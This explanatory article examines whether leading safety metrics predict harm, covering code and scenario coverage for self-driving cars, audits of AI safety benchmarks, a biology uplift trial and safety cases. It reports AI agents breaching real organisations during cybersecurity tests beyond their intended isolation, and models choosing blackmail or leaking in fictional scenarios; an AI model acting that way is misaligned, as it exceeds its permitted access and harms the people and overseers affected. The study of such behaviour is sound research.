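*Code coverage* is the share of a program that a set of tests runs. In *Coverage Is Not Strongly Correlated with Test Suite Effectiveness* (2014), Laura Inozemtseva and Reid Holmes studied how well coverage predicts the ability of tests to find faults. They took five large Java programs, the biggest with 724,000 lines of code, and assembled 31,000 sets of tests at random from each program's existing tests. They made many small changes to the programs, such as replacing "greater than" with "greater than or equal to", and recorded how many of these artificial faults each set detected.

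Test sets with higher code coverage found more faults, but largely because they contained more tests. Among sets of the same size, the correlation between coverage and fault detection was only low to moderate. Stricter kinds of coverage, which require the tests to try different outcomes of each decision in the code, did not predict fault detection any better. Inozemtseva and Holmes concluded that coverage is useful for finding untested parts of a program but is a poor target.

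They measured artificial faults in ordinary software rather than road crashes, and the link between code coverage and harm is probably weaker for self-driving cars. Much of a car's perception comes from a neural network, which runs nearly the same code whatever image it receives. A single photograph of an empty road could exercise almost every line of that code without testing whether the network can recognise a pedestrian. Coverage also can't reveal missing code. If engineers forgot to make the car slow down on ice, tests could run every existing line without revealing the omission.

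*Scenario coverage* is more closely related to driving, because it measures how many of the situations in the car's intended conditions the company has tested. But a company could report 100% coverage after very different amounts of testing, depending on what it counts. If it describes each situation by ten features, such as weather, light and type of road, each with five possible values, it can include every value in five tests. Including every pair of values takes at least 25 tests, and including every combination of all ten features takes nearly ten million.

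Even ten million tests would cover only the features on the list. Koopman gives the example of a car whose designers expect dry weather and light rain in Las Vegas, where it occasionally snows. If snow is missing from the list, the company can complete every scenario without testing the car in snow. Tracking surprises as well as coverage would help reveal the omission.

Full coverage may therefore be necessary for safety, but it isn't sufficient. A gap in coverage is a good reason to delay deployment in the untested conditions, but closing the gap shows only that the company has run the tests. The company also has to weigh each failure by how often the scenario occurs on the road and how much harm the failure could do. A car that fails one scenario in a thousand may be acceptable if the failure involves a rare event at walking speed, but not if it involves turning left across traffic.

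Waymo reconstructed fatal crashes involving human drivers in Chandler, Arizona, and simulated its software in place of the drivers. According to Waymo, the software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started the dangerous situation, and 82% of crashes when it replaced the driver who had to respond.

The first result is unsurprising, because software that obeys the speed limit and can't be drunk won't cause many of the crashes that people cause. The second is more informative, since the software had to respond to someone else's mistake. Waymo also compares its collision avoidance with a model of a sober driver who is watching the danger, a harder standard than the average driver. Both tests give physical reasons to expect fewer deaths. But the Chandler crashes resulted from human error, so they can't show how often Waymo's cars will cause a fatal crash that no human driver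 would have caused.

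## Do AI safety benchmark scores predict harm?

Published research gives little evidence that AI safety benchmark scores predict harm, mainly because researchers have rarely compared the scores with anything that happened outside a test. Driverless taxi companies can eventually check their leading metrics against crash records, but AI developers have no comparable public count of the harm their models cause, so most audits compare one benchmark with another. The closest thing to an outcome study is a 2025 laboratory trial that tested whether AI models that did well on written biology questions helped novices with practical work, but it was too small to give a clear answer.

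### What the scores count

A *safety benchmark* is a set of test prompts or tasks and a rule for scoring how an AI model responds. The model is usually a large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. The usual scores are proportions. A *refusal rate* is the share of harmful requests that the model declines. An *attack success rate* is the share of attempts that get a harmful answer from the model, often through a *jailbreak*, a prompt written to get around its safety training. Other tests measure dangerous knowledge, such as the ability to troubleshoot experiments with viruses, so a high score on them is a warning sign.

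In *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks. They classified 170 (81%) as testing only known risks, typically with prompts written in advance. Just two tested for behaviour nobody had foreseen. Only 79 (38%) had definitions or measures based on an established framework, a regulation or a social standard. Yu and colleagues sorted the benchmarks by hand and describe their counts as indicative.

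They also found that 166 benchmarks (79%) relied mainly or entirely on pass-or-fail scoring. On such a benchmark, a model that writes an insulting joke and a model that explains how to build a weapon can each lose one point. The recordable injury rate similarly counts a cut that needs stitches the same as a death. Thirty-six benchmarks distinguished levels of harm, and 14 of those included a principled reason for the levels used.

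Benchmark scores also vary by chance. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 articles on language-model benchmarks of all kinds. According to *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026), the review found that only 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests when comparing results. Suppose a model refuses 80 of 100 test requests. Its refusal rate over many similar requests could plausibly be from 71% to 87%, so another model that refuses 85 isn't clearly better. That range accounts only for chance in which 100 requests the builders picked, not for the possibility that real users ask for quite different things.

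### Turning refusals into exposure

A refusal rate also leaves out how often people make each kind of request. Yu and colleagues propose a correction:

exposure = (1 − refusal rate) × share of real queries that make this kind of request

The example is Claude 3 Haiku, a model from 2024. The refusal rates come from the AIR 2024 benchmark, and the shares come from WildChat, a collection of about a million real conversations with chatbots.

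| Type of request | Refusal rate | Share of real queries | Unrefused requests per million queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-harm | 97.8% | 0.05% | 11 |
| Hate or toxicity | 95.1% | 0.14% | 69 |
| Violence or extremism | 84.8% | 0.79% | 1,200 |
| Sexual content | 80.6% | 5.93% | 11,500 |

These figures come from the detailed table in the paper's appendix. The shorter table in the main text swaps the refusal rates and the results for violence and sexual content, so those two results don't match the formula. With the swapped refusal rates, the formula gives about 0.0015 for violence and 0.009 for sexual content, but the table prints 0.0115 and 0.0012.

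The refusal rates for violence and sexual content differ by only about four percentage points, but the exposures differ almost tenfold. Yu and colleagues say that their conversion preserves the ranking of models, which is true within one type of request but not necessarily for a total across types. In their data, Gemini 1.5 Pro refuses 83% of all the benchmark's requests and Llama 3 8B refuses 71%. Across the four types in the table, however, Gemini would answer about 19,700 requests per million queries and Llama about 13,700, because Llama refuses more of the sexual requests, which are common. Weighting each type of request by how often users make it therefore changes which model looks safer.

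Neither total measures harm. Sexual content makes up about 90% of Claude 3 Haiku's exposure, and much of it may hurt nobody, while a single answer to a would-be terrorist could do more harm than all the rest. The conversion also assumes that the model refuses real requests as often as test prompts of the same type, which is doubtful if the test prompts are unusually blatant or devious.

Exposure also depends heavily on how many people use a model. Yu and colleagues built a small benchmark in which chatbots respond to American teenagers with mental-health problems. In scenarios about suicide attempts, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5 both gave substandard responses 12.5% of the time. But the estimated burden of potential harm was about 14 times as high for GPT-5.6 Sol, largely because ChatGPT's estimated share of use was 59% and Claude's was 3%. The burden would be more useful to a health official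 deciding which company to approach first, and the failure rate to a parent choosing a chatbot. Both numbers are based on an AI grader's verdicts rather than a count of teenagers who came to harm, and the burden also depends on estimates of usage.

In another illustration, they estimate a chatbot operator's yearly liability for copyright infringement. The benchmark supplies one number, a 0.6% success rate for jailbreaks that ask GPT-4 Turbo for protected text. They combine it with four others:

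- About 3.65 million queries a year, for a platform with a thousand daily users.
- A 1% share of queries that are relevant jailbreak attempts.
- A 0.2% chance that an infringement leads to a lawsuit or payment.
- A typical court award of $31,591.

The product is about $14,000 a year, which they round to $10,000. But the typical award is an average on a logarithmic scale, and a few enormous awards pull the ordinary average far above it. If the awards follow a bell curve on that scale, the ordinary average is about 13 times higher, and the expected liability rises to roughly $180,000 a year. A better benchmark would not correct this error, because the score is only one of the five factors in the product.

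The success rate also describes a single attempt, whereas someone trying to misuse a model can keep trying. If each attempt had a 0.6% chance of working and the attempts were independent, a hundred attempts would succeed at least once 45% of the time. They probably aren't independent, since a model that refuses a request once is likely to refuse it again. Even so, a model with a low attack success rate is more vulnerable to someone who tries many times than to someone who tries once or twice.

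### A constant answer that beats five models

Some scores are a poor guide even to performance on the test. In *Safety, or Just Capability?*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) audited four benchmarks for *agents*, AI models that act through software tools instead of only writing replies. In one of them, R-Judge, a model labels each of 571 records of what agents did as safe or unsafe.

R-Judge's main score is *F1*, which combines two proportions. Precision, *P*, is the share of the model's "unsafe" verdicts that are correct. Recall, *R*, is the share of unsafe records that it catches. The formula is:

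F1 = 2*PR* / (*P* + *R*)

Now suppose a program answers "unsafe" every time without reading anything. It catches every unsafe record, so *R* = 1. Its verdicts are correct whenever the record happens to be unsafe, so its precision equals *p*, the share of unsafe records in the benchmark. Its score is therefore:

F1 = 2*p* / (1 + *p*)

A program that labels every record unsafe would get an F1 score of 0.690 on R-Judge, where 52.7% of the records are unsafe (2 × 0.527 / 1.527). That is higher than the scores of five of the 21 models that Wang and colleagues tested, all of which could tell safe records from unsafe ones at least slightly. If 90% of the records were unsafe, the same program would score 0.947.

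The score can also hide large differences between real models. OpenAI's o3-mini cleared 97% of the safe records but caught only about 55% of the unsafe ones, for an F1 of 0.702. Llama 3.1 8B caught nearly all the unsafe records because it called almost everything unsafe, including 96% of the safe records, yet its published results also imply an F1 of about 0.70. If an operator used these models to monitor agents, o3-mini would miss many dangerous actions, and Llama would raise so many false alarms that the operator would soon start ignoring them.

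This fault is easy to fix by using *balanced accuracy*, the average of the success rates on safe and unsafe records. A model that gives the same answer for every record then scores 0.5, the same as tossing a coin. Reporting the two success rates separately would be even better, because an operator may care more about missed dangers than about false alarms.

### Different benchmarks, different rankings

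Wang and colleagues had enough results to compare three of the agent benchmarks on the same 18 models, released in 2024 and 2025. Besides R-Judge, these were InjecAgent, which tests whether an agent resists malicious instructions planted in the material it reads, and AgentHarm, which measures how much of a harmful task an agent completes when a user asks. Each model below came first on one of the three benchmarks. Scores run from 0 to 1, with higher meaning safer.

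| Model | R-Judge: safe records cleared | InjecAgent: attacks resisted | AgentHarm: harmful work not completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | 0.97 | 0.87 | 0.77 |
| GPT-4.1 nano | 0.79 | 0.94 | 0.42 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.04 | 0.32 | 0.89 |

Llama 3.1 8B had the best score on AgentHarm, the second worst on InjecAgent and the worst on a measure from R-Judge. The benchmarks test different behaviour, so they can disagree without any of them being wrong, but a developer who picks a model by its safety score may pick a different one depending on the benchmark. AgentHarm also counts a failed attempt at a harmful task as safe, so a model can score well because it is incompetent. In that case, a more capable successor may score worse.

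Small samples make these relationships look clearer than they are. Wang and colleagues found an apparent trade-off between R-Judge and AgentHarm in the first seven models, with a rank correlation of −0.64, but the correlation across all 18 models was 0.02. When they drew random groups of seven from the 18, a quarter of the groups had a correlation of at least 0.5, positive or negative.

The best evidence that any of these scores predicts something else is for AgentHarm. Its scores had a correlation of 0.72 with resistance to jailbreaks in a separate test, after adjustment for the models' general knowledge (95% interval 0.17 to 0.97). But both tests measure whether a model goes along with harmful requests. AgentHarm's correlation with whether models avoided blackmail and leaking secrets in fictional scenarios was only 0.13, and Wang and colleagues note that none of their comparison measures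 estimates harm in real use. They were checking one proxy against another, as safety researchers did when they judged leading metrics by the recordable injury rate.

A single benchmark can also mix different kinds of behaviour. *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"* (Stewart, Botter and colleagues, 2026) examined HELM Safety, a widely cited set of benchmarks from Stanford University. Four of its datasets seem to measure how reliably a model refuses harmful requests. On three of them, the average pass rate was between 92% and 94%, which leaves little room to tell models apart. Those three may still help catch a new model that has become worse.

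The fourth dataset, HarmBench, had an average pass rate of 67%. Stewart and colleagues tried to predict some of the results of 81 models on 398 of its prompts from the rest. If HarmBench measured a single tendency to refuse, one number per model should be enough to predict the results well. Their best method using one number per model gave the actual results a typical probability of about 72%. Using three numbers per model, one each for direct requests, requests inside longer passages and requests for copyrighted text, raised this to 77%.

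Copyright accounts for much of the difference. Stewart and colleagues suggest that whether a model reproduces a protected text depends mostly on whether it memorised the text, not on whether it recognises a harmful request. Copyright prompts make up 100 of HarmBench's 400, so a model that refused every dangerous request but reproduced every protected text would score 75%, the same as a model that refused every copyright request but complied with 100 of the 300 dangerous ones.

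Without the copyright prompts, separating direct requests from longer passages improved the typical probability by only about one percentage point. A single score may therefore be an adequate rough summary of the remaining prompts, although separate scores still predicted better every time. The analysis depends on two AI judges and on Stanford's way of running HarmBench, and many of the 81 models are closely related models from the same companies.

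### Safety or general ability?

Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, raised the concern that some safety benchmarks mainly measure how capable a model is. If more capable models always score better, a company can present ordinary technical progress as progress in safety. They checked this by correlating safety scores with a general capability score that explained about 70% of the differences between models across many other tests. They treated a high correlation as a warning sign, but cautioned that a low one doesn't show that a benchmark is good; random scores would also have a correlation near zero.

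Later results suggest that the problem depends on the measure. Wang and colleagues compared agent-safety scores with performance on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. R-Judge's F1 score had a rank correlation of 0.76 with MMLU performance, but the share of safe records that a model labelled safe had a correlation of only 0.16. That second correlation had been 0.85 when they tested only nine models.

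More capable models may behave worse in other ways. Among 21 models, those with more knowledge more often chose blackmail or leaking in the fictional scenarios (a correlation of −0.44 between knowledge and safe behaviour). When Wang and colleagues extended the comparison to 40 models, the correlation weakened to −0.16, though chance could explain the difference. Models with similar knowledge also differed in safety between developers, so general ability doesn't explain all the variation in safety.

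A correlation with capability is, by itself, weak evidence about whether a score predicts harm. If more capable models give fewer wrong answers about drug doses, a benchmark of dosing errors should correlate with capability, and it might also predict poisonings rather well. It would be a mistake, though, to credit the improvement to safety work. With weapons, greater capability may instead increase harm, because a weak model that agrees to help may have nothing useful to offer.

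### From written tests to the laboratory

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* concludes that benchmark performance alone does not reliably predict real-world behaviour. One study it cites found that models with strong benchmark results still gave unsafe or ambiguous clinical answers across more than 300,000 real interactions. A good score therefore does not guarantee safe answers. But almost any system will make some mistakes in 300,000 interactions, and testing whether scores predict those mistakes would require checking whether higher-scoring models made fewer of them.

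In biology, written tests can be compared more directly with practical results. Developers worry that a model could help an untrained person make a dangerous virus, and they have often judged this risk with written questions. The Virology Capabilities Test has 322 questions about troubleshooting experiments. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, reports that OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94% of expert virologists on questions in their own specialties. According to Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*, the experts averaged 22%, while recent models working alone scored 55% to 61%.

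Novices with a model's help scored only 28% in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026). They used somewhat older models, but the gap suggests that people without training don't get everything a model knows out of it, even on paper. The study gave ten people from fields such as English and philosophy a range of written biology tests over two months, and gave 47 people with scientific and programming backgrounds longer computer tasks. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026), which compares such studies, gives the overall result as a 4.16-fold improvement in novices' accuracy.

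Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested whether such help carries over to the laboratory. They randomly assigned 153 people with almost no laboratory experience to use either the internet alone (76 people) or the internet and leading AI models (77 people). The participants worked without instruction for up to 39 four-hour sessions in the summer of 2025, on tasks that resemble the stages of building a virus from its genetic sequence. The models ran without their usual safety filters, and the staff who judged the results didn't know which group had produced them.

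Four people in the AI group (5.2%) and five in the internet group (6.6%) completed the three core tasks, which was the main outcome. The AI group's success rate was 0.79 times the internet group's, with a 95% interval from 0.24 to 2.62. AI access might therefore have reduced the chance of success by about three-quarters or more than doubled it.

Other results favored the AI group. In that group, 69% succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55% of the others, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. The AI group also had more people reach 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked. After seeing the data, Hong and colleagues added an analysis that pooled all the tasks. They estimated that AI multiplied the chance of success on a typical task by 1.42, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62.

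The trial had little chance of detecting a moderate effect because so few people finished. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it, while experts and experienced forecasters had predicted 12% and 27%. At the success rate the internet group achieved, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. Its result is weak evidence that the models gave no help, but it counts against assuming that a fourfold improvement on paper means a fourfold improvement in the lab, because the intervals for both the core tasks and the typical task end well below four.

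The trial also doesn't show whether a higher written score goes with more practical help. Everyone in the AI group could choose among the same leading models, so the trial compared access to AI with no access. Validating the score would require testing whether higher-scoring models help people more. Medical researchers make this kind of comparison when they plot each treatment's effect on a surrogate against its effect on patients. Completing the tasks is also only a proxy for harm. The trial left out obtaining materials and setting up a laboratory, and an attacker would also need a dangerous virus and a way to spread it.

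Hong and colleagues offer two explanations for the gap between the written test results and the laboratory results. Benchmark questions use expert language and leave out manual skills, so they may exaggerate what a beginner can do with a model. Participants in both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because a video can show what healthy cells look like. Participants may also not have known how to use the models well, and 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image. But people who used the models more didn't succeed more often at growing cells, so practice alone may not have been enough.

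The models' mistakes seem to have mattered too. Rodriguez, Mak, Admans and colleagues (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, reviewed the participants' conversations and found that the models frequently gave incorrect advice, such as recommending the wrong DNA fragments. They report that models from 2026 give more accurate advice, so the trial may understate how much current models could help a novice. But more accurate written advice is again a proxy for laboratory success, and no later randomised laboratory trial appears to have tested the 2026 models. Two earlier laboratory studies had eight and ten participants, too few to substitute for such a trial.

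### Agents that reached real systems

In 2026, AI agents attacked real organisations during cybersecurity tests. METR reported in August that about 700 of some 1,200 OpenAI agents had joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, although the testers had meant to keep the agents isolated. *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (Anadolu Agency, 2026) describes similar breaches during tests that the developer had set up wrongly.

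None of the benchmark audits discussed here examines whether published safety scores gave any warning of these attacks. Researchers would need the models' scores from before the attacks, along with the scores of models that went through similar tests without attacking anyone. Without that comparison, a bad score found afterwards would prove as little as the warning signs that investigators find in a refinery's files after an explosion.

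The usual scores may not have helped. A refusal rate measures how often a model refuses harmful requests, but these agents were assigned to hack as part of a cybersecurity test, and the harm came from which computers they hacked. Yu and colleagues also found that 143 of their 210 benchmarks (68%) rely on single exchanges, which give a model no chance to carry out an attack over many steps. A test of whether agents stay within the systems their instructions allow would measure something closer to the harm, though researchers would still need to check its results against later incidents.

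### What narrow tests are good for

In *Between Rigor and Reality*, Li, Tang and colleagues (2026) interviewed five people who build safety benchmarks. The builders said benchmarks should let developers measure progress, make it possible to compare models across companies, and help outsiders hold developers to account. One stressed that a published benchmark lets people judge a developer by a test the developer didn't design. This is an advantage over private testing, in which each company can choose its own questions and keep the answers to itself.

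Narrow tests also find faults. If a model gives usable instructions for a crime in response to a test prompt, it can do the same for a customer, and engineers can try to fix the problem before release. They don't need a statistical link with deaths or injuries to justify that work. Clean results are less informative. By the same formula as for miles without a death, a model that fails none of 400 test prompts could still fail up to about 0.75% of similar ones. If users made a million such requests a year, they could get as many as 7,500 harmful answers. The calculation doesn't apply to requests unlike those in the test.

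One benchmark builder said safety benchmarks are often part of a public-relations campaign, and another worried that they give developers a false sense of safety. A third, who worked on mental health, said that even clinical psychiatrists struggled to agree on which responses were harmful, so his team held repeated training sessions and several rounds of rating. If experts disagree that much, a small difference between two models' scores may depend on who wrote the scoring key.

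The builders who worked in industry also told Li and colleagues that they didn't use published benchmarks to evaluate deployed systems. They relied on attempts to break the model, users' feedback and records of what users had typed. Five people found largely through the researchers' own contacts aren't enough to show how common this is. But companies with such records could check whether models with better benchmark scores give fewer harmful answers in use, while outsiders who have only the scores can't.

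Benchmarks also tend to become less useful after publication, because developers' training data soon includes the prompts. One builder said that a prompt is valid only until he shares it, so he gives each of his datasets an expiry date and replaces it regularly. The other four builders had never updated their benchmarks and had no plans to. One had intended to, but couldn't tell whether anyone was using his.

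## What must an argument from a leading metric to an outcome contain?

An argument from a leading metric to an outcome, called a *linking argument*, must contain an account of how the condition the metric measures leads to harm, evidence for each step, and the reading that would indicate a problem. Its main advantage over a correlation alone is that people can check each step and find which one failed.

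### A fleet that follows too closely

One of the metrics on Koopman's 2020 list was how often a self-driving car follows too closely to stop if the vehicle ahead brakes hard. Suppose a fleet drives 10 million miles in a year, 3% of them too close. The company assumes that the car ahead brakes hard once every 10,000 miles, and that a fifth of the hard stops that happen while the gap is short end in a crash. The expected number of crashes is:

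10,000,000 × 0.03 × 1/10,000 × 1/5 = 6

The fleet drives 300,000 miles with a short gap, meets 30 hard stops over that distance and crashes in six of those stops.

At the end of the year, the company counts 18 such crashes. If six were the right expectation, chance would produce 18 or more only about once in 18,000 years of driving like this, so some part of the argument is wrong. Any one of the three assumptions could account for the excess:

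| | Miles with a short gap | Hard stops in those miles | Crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction | 300,000 | 30 | 6 |
| The cars follow too closely more often than the company thought | 900,000 | 90 | 18 |
| Hard braking is more common where gaps are short | 300,000 | 90 | 18 |
| More of the hard stops end in a crash | 300,000 | 30 | 18 |

The company can use its driving logs to tell these apart. Suppose they show that the cars met 90 hard stops in the 300,000 miles they drove with short gaps. Hard braking was then three times as common in those miles as the company assumed, perhaps because short gaps and hard braking both happen in dense traffic. The fleet's overall average would not have revealed this. If the cars met another 910 hard stops in the remaining 9.7 million miles, the average would still be one in 10,000 miles, as the company assumed.

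The company can now correct its target. With hard braking three times as common, it has to reduce close following from 3% of miles to 1% to get back to six crashes. It also matters which miles those are. Suppose half of the short-gap miles are on open roads, where only 15 of the 90 hard stops happen. If engineers eliminate close following on open roads but not in dense traffic, the metric falls by half, but the expected number of crashes falls only from 18 to 15.

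A correct total would not have proved every step correct. If hard braking had been twice as common as assumed but only a tenth of the stops had ended in a crash, the company would still have counted six crashes and not noticed either error. It would have been unprepared if either number had changed, for example if a wet winter had made more of the stops end in crashes.

By contrast, to predict crashes from code coverage, the share of the car's code that tests have run, the company would need to know how many faults the untested lines contain, how often driving triggers each fault, how often the backup systems fail to catch it, and how often a crash results. Koopman's list includes code coverage but doesn't supply these steps. The study of Java programs measured how many artificial faults the tests found, so it helps with the first step at most. If the company has tested 90% of its code and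 then has 18 crashes, it can't tell whether that is more than it should have expected at 90% coverage.

### The parts of the argument

The following-distance argument has seven parts, and leaving any of them out makes it harder to use or to check.

| Part | In the example |
|---|---|
| Named outcome | Crashes in which the fleet's car hits the car ahead |
| Causal path | Short gap, then hard braking ahead, then too little room to stop |
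| The metric's place on the path | At the start, before anyone brakes |
| Assumptions | Hard braking is equally common at all gaps; a fifth of hard stops at short gaps end in a crash |
| Evidence for each step | Gap measurements, records of hard stops, braking tests on a track |
| Threshold | 3% of miles, because that implies six crashes |
| What a breach obliges people to do | A named manager lowers the fleet's top speed in traffic until engineers find the cause |

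The argument must define the outcome carefully because a metric may predict one harm and miss another. Koopman and Widen (2024), in *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles*, report that emergency services in San Francisco recorded at least 55 cases of driverless taxis interfering with their work. Some driverless cars stop where they are when they can't handle a situation safely. That may prevent a crash, but it can also delay a fire engine. If a company names only crashes as the outcome, it will count these stops as safe behaviour.

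Choosing which step on the path to measure involves a compromise. Counting hard stops at short gaps would predict crashes better than counting short gaps, because only one assumed step would remain between the metric and a crash. But the company would get the warning later, and it would be based on 30 events instead of 300,000 miles of driving.

The threshold has to be based on the hazard, and a breach has to lead to action. Nancy Leveson (2015), in *A Systems Approach to Risk Management Through Leading Safety Indicators*, describes failures of both kinds at the Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, which released a toxic gas in 1984. The plant had a refrigeration unit to keep the chemical at a safe temperature. When staff turned the unit off, probably to save money, they also raised the alarm temperature to match the way the plant was now running, so the alarm could no longer give an early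 warning that the chemical was heating up. Two years before the release, an audit had found many of the safety devices inoperable or inadequate, but the company did not make sure they were fixed.

### Choosing metrics from the hazard

*Developing process safety indicators* (2006), a guide for hazardous plants from Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), recommends starting with the risks and choosing leading metrics last. Managers first list what could go wrong, such as a tank leaking because a valve has worn out. They identify the *risk control system* meant to prevent it, in this case inspection and maintenance, and write down what success would look like. They then choose a lagging metric that shows whether the system has succeeded, and finally leading metrics that show whether its most important parts are working. A company that starts with its existing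 data instead will probably find a metric first and a justification afterwards.

HSE's main example is a site with 160 tanks of flammable, toxic and corrosive liquids. For inspection and maintenance, the lagging metric is the number of unexpected leaks from failed equipment. HSE considers four leading metrics and keeps two: the share of critical equipment that works to specification when inspected, and the share of repairs that staff finish on time. It drops progress with the inspection schedule, which companies often use, because the condition of the equipment is "much closer to the desired outcome".

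HSE also wants a tolerance for each leading metric, the point at which senior managers must hear about a problem. The management team sets it, not the person responsible for the work, so a maintenance manager can't decide for herself how many overdue repairs are acceptable.

Pairing leading and lagging metrics helps managers learn when the two disagree. If the leading metrics are poor but the lagging one is good, HSE suggests the leading metrics are probably too far from the control that matters. For example, a site might be counting induction courses when safety depends on training for a particular process. If the leading metrics are good but the lagging one is poor, the control probably doesn't work.

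The first diagnosis is risky when the lagging events are rare. A site that averages one leak a year will have none in about 37% of years (e^−1). If its managers see many overdue repairs and no leaks, the metric may be useless or they may have been lucky, so dropping it after one good year would be a mistake.

HSE's method still gives some weight to convenience. Its checklist for the final choice includes whether someone in the organisation already records the information. For operating procedures, HSE considers the share that are clearly written and easy to understand, but chooses the share that staff review on time. HSE says this is the only candidate that measures a procedure's quality once it is in use. That seems wrong, because staff can review a confusing procedure on schedule without making it clearer.

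### Monitoring assumptions

Leveson starts from the assumptions that engineers make when they analyse a system's hazards. She defines a leading indicator as a warning sign that one of those assumptions has failed or is weakening. Each indicator comes with a record of the assumption behind it, how and when to check it, and what to do if it no longer holds. She wants companies to plan the response beforehand, because people under pressure tend to explain away a warning.

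One of her examples is TCAS, a device that warns pilots of an approaching aircraft and tells them to climb or descend. Its designers assumed that airliners fly at up to 600 knots, so two of them could approach each other at up to 1,200 knots. They also assumed that traffic density might reach 0.3 aircraft per square nautical mile by 1990 and would not exceed that for the next 20 years. Many of the device's calculations depend on this density, so somebody has to monitor the traffic and redo the calculations if it gets denser.

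Other assumptions concerned people. TCAS and a controller on the ground might give a pilot conflicting instructions, and the designers' solution was that the pilot should always follow TCAS. In 2002, two aircraft collided over Überlingen in Germany. Leveson lists three assumptions that had failed:

- The control centre would have two controllers on duty. It had been breaking this rule at night for some time.
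- The airline would train its pilots to follow TCAS. It had not done so for a long time.
- Pilots would follow TCAS when the instructions conflicted. Nobody knows whether pilots had broken this rule before, because nobody had checked.

The first two would have been easy to check from a staff roster and a training manual. Neither check needs a probability or a count of near misses, so an argument from a metric to an outcome doesn't have to be numerical. But it has to explain why the roster matters, and the design of TCAS provides that explanation.

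Leveson distrusts estimates of how likely an assumption is to fail, so she would consider monitoring any assumption that could plausibly fail during the system's life. One reason for her distrust is the Boeing 787 battery, which engineers expected to fail once in 10 million flight hours but which failed twice in the first 52,000. This is good evidence against trusting the estimate, but even a bad estimate can be useful if someone compares it with what happens. Here the comparison made the error obvious, because at the expected rate the chance of two or more failures in that time was about 1 in 74,000.

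Monitoring every plausible failure could produce a very long list. An early version of the method, applied to the management of NASA's Space Shuttle programme, identified 250 risks. Leveson points out that before NASA lost the shuttle Columbia, it was already collecting 600 metrics a month, none of which helped to predict the loss. Most of the 250 risks did not need continual monitoring, because NASA could deal with them through design or planning.

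A related method yielded 43 warning signs at a drinking-water plant. The operators already used six of them, and they and their managers thought 14 were important enough to add to the plant's safety system. This suggests that starting from the hazard reveals warning signs people have overlooked, though it doesn't show that the new signs predicted any contamination. Leveson calls her experience of the method anecdotal and says it needs more careful evaluation.

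### How a safety case uses a metric

A large system needs many linking arguments. Its safety case, a structured argument that the system is acceptably safe, brings them together. According to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), the method formally began in Britain's nuclear industry in 1965. Engineers often draw the argument as a diagram, with the main claim at the top and smaller claims below that together support it. They divide the claims until each is narrow enough to support with evidence.

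*Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) describes four components of a safety case. The scope states which system the case covers and under what conditions. The objectives state what counts as safe enough. The arguments explain why the system meets those objectives, and the evidence supports the arguments. The developer usually writes the case, an independent reviewer examines it, and a board or regulator uses it to make a decision. Everyone assumes the system is unsafe until the case shows otherwise. The case has to explain why the test results mean that the system is safe, so it isn't enough to show that the developer ran the best available tests.

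For the following-distance fleet, one claim might be that its cars will hit the car ahead no more than six times in 10 million miles. It would depend on other claims about how often the cars follow too closely, how often traffic brakes hard and how often the cars fail to stop. Each of these can have its own metric.

ANSI/UL 4600, an American safety standard for autonomous vehicles, calls such a metric a *safety performance indicator* (SPI). Koopman's *A More Precise Definition for ANSI/UL 4600 Safety Performance Indicators (SPIs)* requires an SPI to have a measured value, a threshold and a claim in the safety case that depends on how the value compares with the threshold. If the value breaches the threshold, the claim is false and the company has to repair its argument. A metric without a threshold or a claim is only a key performance indicator. One example is how smoothly a car takes corners,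 which matters to passengers but may have little to do with crashes.

Some of the most useful SPIs reveal problems that don't show in how the car drives. *Safety Performance Indicator (SPI) metrics (Metrics Episode 14)* (2020), another post in Koopman's series, gives the example of a car with two computers, either of which can drive it if the other fails. The safety case assumes that each computer fails once a year, but one is actually failing every ten minutes, and a passenger could ride all day without noticing.

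For example, suppose both computers fail at the same rate, their failures are independent and a failed computer restarts in one second. If each fails once a year, both will be down together about once in 16 million years. If each fails every ten minutes, both will be down together about once in 50 hours. Single failures are about 50,000 times as frequent in the second case, and the increase in double failures is the square of that. A company that waits for a double failure will learn of the problem far later than one that counts single failures.

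Koopman's rule that a breach makes the claim false is too strict when the metric is a count of rare events. Suppose a safety case allows one incident of a given type per 100 million kilometres. A car that exactly meets this standard has about a 10% chance of an incident in its first 10 million kilometres. Koopman recognises this in his post and recommends looking at the whole fleet's history. A company could investigate the first incident but withdraw the claim only after, say, four in 100 million kilometres, which would happen by chance about 2% of the time in a fleet that exactly meets the standard.

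A larger problem is that a metric can meet the definition of an SPI without having any known connection to harm. The post names test coverage as a possible metric, so a company could put the claim "our tests run at least 90% of the code" in its safety case. Coverage of 85% would prove the claim false, but it would not be evidence about crashes unless the company had also explained how untested code causes them. The post adds that anything outside the safety case is "by definition not related to safety", and Koopman and Widen note that under UL 4600, whoever writes the case defines what "safe" means. The standard therefore depends on reviewers asking why each claim matters, and critics doubt that reviewers can do this well.

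### Thresholds for AI models

Buhl and colleagues apply the method to *frontier AI*, meaning the most capable general-purpose systems. They sketch a safety case for a model that anyone can use online. The objective is to keep the chance of the model causing an event with 1,000 or more deaths below one in 10 million a year. The argument is that the model isn't capable enough to cause such an event even if it tries. Experts decide which dangerous abilities would be necessary, and tests show that the model lacks them.

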